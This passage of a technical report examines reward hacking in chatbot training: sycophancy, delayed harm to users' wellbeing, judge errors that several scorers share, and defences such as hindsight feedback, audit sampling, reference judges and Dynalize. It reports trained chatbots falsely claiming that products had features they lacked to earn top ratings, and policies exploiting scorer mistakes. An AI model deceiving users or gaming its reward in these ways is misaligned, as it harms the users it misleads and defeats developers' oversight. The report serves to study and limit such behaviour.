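With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of customers therefore bought something that did not meet their one requirement, yet almost all gave the chatbot top ratings, because it had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, true utility rose during training and ended above zero. It was still positive (0.12 with PPO) when the much weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes instead. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

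A follow-up experiment with 200 people tested two chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Each participant got a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, and decided what to buy. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product was suitable, and those who had bought something could return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
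|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants surveyed at the end of the conversation would have rated the two chatbots about equally, and the difference appeared only after they learned the outcome. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward behavior that causes harm later, though the harm here was an imaginary purchase that didn't suit the buyer, and participants learned this within minutes.

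Hindsight feedback helps only with outcomes the simulation reveals. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one, so the customer bought it and was satisfied. The simulated outcome confirmed that the racks were adjustable but didn't reveal the cheaper option, so the feedback gave the chatbot no incentive to mention it.

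### Can simulated outcomes stand in for mental health?

Simulated outcomes let an evaluator judge advice by its likely consequences instead of its tone, and they are most useful where those consequences are well understood. A simulation could show that a user who stopped heart medication later had a stroke, and the evaluator would then mark down the warm encouragement to stop. It could also show a plausible reply from a partner who receives an angry message written by a chatbot.

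Loneliness and dependence are harder to assess. In the shopping task, a table of product features shows whether the customer got what they needed, but there is no such table for how a lonely person will feel after a month of daily conversations. If a simulated user becomes isolated, that is only the world model's prediction, and real people may act differently. A world model trained mostly on text that praises emotional support might predict that everyone feels better.

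Hindsight also offers weaker protection when the harm is to a user's mental health. It works for a question like whether a television has 8K resolution because the chatbot's words can't change the answer. But a user's mental state after a conversation depends partly on that conversation, so a simulator needs the conversation as input to predict it. A chatbot could then learn to write replies that make the simulator predict a happy user.

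The delay itself matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see $N$ steps of the outcome, their comparison of two policies can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Harm that builds up slowly therefore requires a long simulation, and a simulator's own errors may grow along the way. The researchers acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture complex chains of events over long periods.

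### What happens to real users over weeks?

Several recent trials have followed real users, which matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed trial of a chatbot's style. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

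The warmer versions raised distress at parting from the chatbot by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8. They had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). But 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that the warmer versions led to one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

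In the first session, people rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

The topic also had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics. This may be a missed benefit rather than a direct harm. The emotional group was no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, and the political group was better off, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to that separate group.

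Sycophantic chatbots may also affect users' relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans took part in a three-week trial, and most discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to neutral and challenging ones, so, as in the shopping task, people favored a chatbot that had a worse later outcome.

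### Conflicting results on loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), more emotionally dependent on it (0.10) and less social (−0.05), after adjusting for where they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists preregistered questions about the type of chatbot and the type of conversation rather than the amount of use.

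Adjusted for daily use, average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks (−0.02), as did time spent with other people (−0.02). Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The randomized results partly contradict those of Kirk and colleagues. In the ChatGPT trial, an emotionally engaging voice led to less dependence than plain text (−0.11), although the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations also led to less dependence than open-ended ones (−0.06). In the British trial, warmth increased attachment, and emotional conversations raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with political ones. The trials are not directly comparable, because the first tested a voice and the second a relationship-seeking personality, and they compared different conversation topics. Even so, the conflict makes it risky to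 treat a friendly tone as a sign of delayed harm.

Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mostly from repeated use, not from whether it had personal information about them. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times but was not an experiment. Feeling more supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness later through one path, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

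All of these effects are averages, and none of the trials was large enough to measure rare, serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no such case. The British researchers also monitored participants throughout, and Akbulut and colleagues changed their chatbot's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes intensified users' emotions. Vulnerable users may fare worse with ordinary products, and a policy can learn to single them out for harmful replies.

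### Later outcomes as a training signal

None of these trials used its results to train a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future work could learn from long-term user outcomes. The outcomes in the shopping task were simulated.

Real outcomes would be a slow and noisy reward. Reinforcement learning normally scores each response within seconds, while a loneliness survey gives one number after weeks of conversations, without showing which ones mattered. A simple comparison of averages would need about 4,400 users per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between two policies. Adjusting for how users felt at the start would reduce that number, but a developer would still need far more than one batch of training conversations.

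A survey score would also be a proxy that training could exploit. A policy rewarded for low loneliness scores might help people make friends or persuade them that they don't need any.

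## How can developers detect and limit the effect?

To find harm that the scorer missed, a developer has to ask people to label a sample of the conversations it passed. Rereading the conversations it flagged can't reveal these misses.

### How many conversations must people read?

Suppose a share $p$ of the passed conversations is harmful and reviewers read $n$ of them, chosen at random. The chance that they find no harmful one is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A clean audit therefore gives a 95% upper bound of

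$$p \;\le\; \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers label 300 conversations and find none harmful, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels with none harmful, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes each. If the reviewers find one harmful conversation among $n$ labels, the bound rises to $4.7/n$, and the same claim requires about 47,000 labels. The result applies only to the policy they audited, since further training can change the rate.

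In the earlier example of a million conversations, the scorer missed 100 harmful ones among about 989,000 that it passed, or roughly 1 in 10,000. An audit of 30,000 passed conversations would find about three harmful ones if the reviewers made no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, they would report about 300 false cases along with the three real ones.

Model reviewers may do worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on whether medical answers met specific requirements. In 4.4% of its verdicts, the most accurate candidate, GPT-5, accepted a requirement that the panel considered unmet. A harm judge that wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless conversations would produce about 1,320 false positives in the same audit.

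The developer could subtract the expected number of false cases, but would need to know the reviewers' error rate very precisely. Measuring a 1% error rate with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points takes about four million conversations already known to be harmless. A second reading takes less work. If two reviewers made independent errors, both would wrongly flag only about three of the 30,000 conversations, but reviewers tend to misjudge the same difficult cases. They also overlook harm. If they recognize only half of it, 30,000 clean labels support an upper bound on the harm rate of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

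Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by using stratified sampling, which draws more heavily on conversations where misses are likely. Suppose developers use sensitive topics or a second judge's warnings to flag 20,000 of the passed conversations, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. If reviewers read 10,000 of the flagged conversations and 20,000 of the other 969,000, they would find about 40 misses, compared with about three in a simple random sample of 30,000. The standard error of the estimated total would be about 32 instead of 57. A simple random sample would need about 90,000 labels to be as precise. Labelling errors would also distort the estimate less, because the flagged group would yield 40 real cases and about 100 false ones.

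Even if reviewers found no misses in their 20,000 conversations from the large remaining group, that group could still contain up to about 145. Stratified sampling is therefore better for finding misses than for showing that they are rare. Choosing the suspicious group by training score alone would leave out the confident misses.

However many transcripts people read, measuring delayed harm still requires following up with users.

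### What a reference judge adds

A reference judge, like the two in the Jev experiments, can read far more conversations than people can. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Rubric Dropout* while training an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to 1,000 separate questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

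The divergence between the two curves is more informative than the size of the gap. A judge that is always too harsh or too lenient by the same amount can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Divergence could still mislead if the reference judge's errors changed along with the policy's style. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers, which had become more repetitive and template-like. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks.

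For a tail objective, the reference judge should rank a random sample of all conversations and identify the worst 1% by its own scores. If it rescored only the training scorer's worst 1%, it could reveal false alarms but not the conversations that the training scorer wrongly left out.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured more directly how much a policy gained from its judge's mistakes. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it.

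The three frontier models used the same rubrics as the training judge, so they could not detect faults that the rubrics left out. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one, even after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model's answers were less factually correct and less concise. A reference judge for harm should likewise be given different questions from the training scorer. In the booking experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini did not flag the policy's steering until the researchers asked about it specifically.

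Another warning sign in that study requires no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores, while the training reward kept rising. This measurement has no direct equivalent for a harm classifier without written criteria.

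### Errors that judges share

A reference judge reveals only errors that it does not share with the training scorer, because subtracting one score from the other cancels true harm and leaves the difference between their errors:

$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{ref}}$$

If both judges give the heart-medication conversation a harm score of 0.02 when its true harm is 0.8, both errors are −0.78 and the difference between their scores is zero.

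Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. Each question had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth only about

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

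independent votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so judges may do better on clear-cut harm.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. The same scores could come from accurate judges, or from judges that share a mistake about answers whose true quality is different. Developers therefore need outside evidence, but a single reference judge isn't fully reliable, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by all the training judges. In theory, two reference judges with independent mistakes would solve this problem. In practice, the two that Afrin and Shihab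 compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended ones, so on open-ended tasks the choice of reference judge could determine whether training appears to have worked.

### A larger or more gradual tail

Raising $\alpha$ is the simplest change to the training itself. The earlier bound on the average error in the tail was $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 1% makes the bound ten times smaller. If false alarms with very high scores make up 0.5% of conversations, they can fill half of the worst 1% but only a twentieth of the worst 10%.

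A larger $\alpha$ reduces the weight of real catastrophes as well as false alarms. In the novelist example, the false alarm added 30 to the harm penalty at $\alpha = 0.01$. With the same cutoff and $\alpha = 0.1$, it would add 3, which is still far more than the 0.5 that the policy receives for a helpful answer. Trimming the highest losses also reduces the influence of false alarms, but it can discard the worst real harm.

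The experiments give little guidance on the best $\alpha$. In the film-review task that Liu and colleagues used, training at $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.1 lowered the average of the worst 20% of scores from 0.66 to 0.45 and raised the average of the worst 80% from 0.79 to 0.84. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard deviations between runs were around 0.25, and the scorer used in training also graded the results.

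A gradual schedule like the one in RA-RLHF still ends with the same narrow tail and the same scorer errors. Starting the narrowing later also made little difference to sentiment or perplexity when Chaudhary and colleagues compared a schedule that began after 30 iterations with one that began after the first. Average sentiment was 1.57 with the later start and 1.62 with the earlier one, and perplexity was 46.3 and 47.0, respectively.

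A larger $\alpha$ mainly helps with false alarms. It could also shift the policy toward harmful answers that the classifier misses, because the cutoff falls as the tail grows. Once a candid answer that scores 0.20 is in the tail, training makes it less likely, and some of the lost probability may go to a harmful answer that scores 0.02. Neither a larger $\alpha$ nor a gradual schedule helps a classifier detect delayed harm.

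### Several scorers instead of one

A developer can also train on the combined scores of several harm scorers. Averaging reduces errors that only some of them make. If each scorer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the error of the average over $J$ scorers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five scorers reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 50%. Averaging several yes-or-no verdicts also produces a graded score, and graded rewards worked better than binary ones in the Jev experiments.

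An uncertainty penalty raises the harm score when the scorers disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula. For harm scores it is

$$\tilde S = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{S_j/\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For large $\beta$ the result is close to the mean, and for small $\beta$ it is close to the highest score. Suppose three scorers give a harmful answer 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.18, which is below a cutoff of 0.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.39 and puts the answer in the tail.

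The uncertainty penalty helps when at least one scorer detects the harm. If all three rate the answer 0.02, the combined score is 0.02 for any $\beta$. The penalty catches some harm that averaging would miss, but it also creates more false alarms. The novelist's conversation, for example, would enter the tail if only one of the three scorers wrongly gave it 0.50. Averaging works better against false alarms that the scorers don't share. Neither method can detect delayed harm if every scorer's only input is the transcript.

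Afrin and Shihab tested several ways to combine five judges' scores on 120 school mathematics problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule selected one. The plain average selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the uncertainty penalty for 13, and the best single judge for 9. None of the rules was clearly better than the plain average. The five-judge ensemble selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The experiment only selected from finished answers and did not involve training, and the small model got only about 3% of its answers right.

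Running every scorer on every conversation multiplies the compute needed. Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout avoids this for rubric-based judges by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. For the eight-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave its answers late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The science scores still fell by 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Changing the criteria made exploitation harder but did not prevent it.

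### Retraining the scorer

As the policy's text changes, developers can label some of its new outputs and retrain the scorer on them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model provided preferences in place of human labellers. They trained a much smaller reward model on these preferences, then used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy.

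The gap between the training reward and the gold reward shrank from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Two choices helped most:

- training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds, not only the latest ones
- restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round

Continuing to train the previous policy worked badly because policies that had already exploited one reward model were hard to repair with the next. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one, although ensembles improved when the reward models were larger.

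These results come from small models and general instructions, and the gold model supplied both the labels and the final measurement. Human labels on harm would be noisier and more expensive.

Retraining corrects different errors depending on which conversations people label. Labels on the tail can correct false alarms, but correcting misses requires labels on conversations the classifier passed. An audit can provide some of these. Learning to detect delayed harm requires labels that reflect later outcomes. Hindsight feedback can provide them where a simulation predicts those outcomes well.

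Repeated retraining also takes a lot of computing power. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, reduce the computation by updating only a small part of the reward model and giving it access to the policy's internal activations. With this method, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The method needs no new human labels, because it treats the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt as a preference pair. This is a serious drawback for a harm scorer, because if a missed harmful answer has the best score, the update treats it as the preferred answer and may strengthen the mistake.

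### A KL penalty on every conversation

In RA-RLHF, the KL penalty applies only to the selected episodes. The method of Liu and colleagues has a similar gap, because the penalty is part of each response's return and has no effect once that return exceeds the tail threshold. A developer can close the gap by keeping the two terms separate and minimizing

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(S) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

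The average in the second term covers every conversation in the batch.

This matters more if the developer adjusts $\beta$ automatically. In RA-RLHF, each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%. Suppose the target divergence is 1, the worst 1% of episodes have an average divergence of 0.1, and the rest average 2. If the algorithm measures only the worst 1%, it lowers $\beta$ by 2% at every step, to 13% of its original value after 100 steps. If it measures the whole batch, the average divergence is 1.98, and it raises $\beta$ to about seven times its original value over the same period.

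None of the tail-training experiments compares the two versions, so the case for the broader penalty rests on this reasoning. In ordinary training, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that a KL penalty worked reasonably well, but that penalizing large gradients usually worked better, especially with a weak reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy moves without correcting the faulty score.

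A penalty over all conversations can slow drift towards needless refusals or missed harm, and can limit style changes outside the tail that might cause delayed harm. Neither this penalty nor coverage control removes harm that the starting model already does. The penalty also slows useful changes, and the developer must run the starting model on every conversation.

### Dynalize

Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues developed for their counselling model, adds new penalties while training is under way. It works in a cycle:

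1. Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. Labels show which responses scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes each one as a rule that a judge can check on a single reply.
3. The system keeps a proposed rule only if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts and no existing rule covers it. It adds at most one rule per cycle.
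4. A smaller model checks every new response against all the active rules.
5. The system drops a rule when no response in a training step breaks it.

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ at step $t$ is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of active rules, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response breaks rule $j$ and 0 otherwise. A reply that breaks two rules loses 1 point. The large model works in the background, so training does not have to wait for it.

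Baldo and colleagues trained one policy on the reward model alone and one with Dynalize, for 200 steps each. They did this for counselling and again for creative writing. The table shows the results on outside benchmarks.

| Task and scale | Training | Best checkpoint | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval, 1–6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
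| Creative writing (EQ-Bench, 0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench, 0–100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the reward model gave its highest scores to the policy trained on it alone, even though that policy's benchmark results were falling. Dynalize's results also fell from their best checkpoint, but by much less.

In the counselling test, GLM 5.2 proposed the rules, played the patients and judged the conversations. To check whether this favoured Dynalize, the team had two other models judge the same conversations. At the last step, Kimi-K3 gave Dynalize 4.06 and the other policy 3.54, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave them 4.06 and 3.36. Dynalize's advantage does not depend on having GLM 5.2 as the judge, though GLM 5.2 still simulated the patients in all the conversations.

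Most of the 20 rules for counselling concerned style, such as not asking several questions at once or lecturing the patient unprompted. At the end of training, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone broke more than four of these rules on average, while Dynalize's replies broke fewer than two. Dynalize's lead in the benchmark scores late in training was also larger for how well the policy communicated as an AI (1.14 points) than for clinical accuracy (0.19 points). The experiment is good evidence that Dynalize suppresses repetitive habits, but much weaker evidence that it would suppress severe harm.

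The team also tested whether training on longer conversations would prevent the problem without new rules. The policy generated up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward was the average score of those replies. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it could have detected repetition. With the reward model alone, the benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, the benchmark score stayed high, and some of the rules were the same as before.

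To retrain the reward model, the team paired high-scoring replies that broke no rules with replies to the same prompts that broke at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 training examples. Accuracy on test data almost didn't change, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. Dynalize found bad habits with the new reward model too, mostly different from the earlier ones. Because the team retrained only once, these results don't contradict the gradual improvement that Wolf and colleagues found over several rounds.

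Dynalize could reduce misses under a tail objective, though nobody has tested this combination. If a rule against encouraging patients to stop their medication added 0.5 to the harm score, the missed answer would rise from 0.02 to 0.52 and enter the tail. To propose that rule, the model that writes the rules would have to read responses outside the tail and recognize the harm. Dynalize doesn't correct false alarms, and a badly worded rule would create new ones. It could reduce delayed harm only if the harm came from a visible habit, such as urging users to confide in the chatbot instead of their friends.

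Rare harm is even harder for Dynalize to catch, because it can only act on behaviour that appears in the responses it samples. Over 200 steps, the large model reads about 1,280 responses. If one response in 10,000 were catastrophic, the chance of the sample containing any would be 12%. A new rule requires examples from two prompts in the same cycle, and the chance of finding them at any point during training would be about 1 in 5,000.
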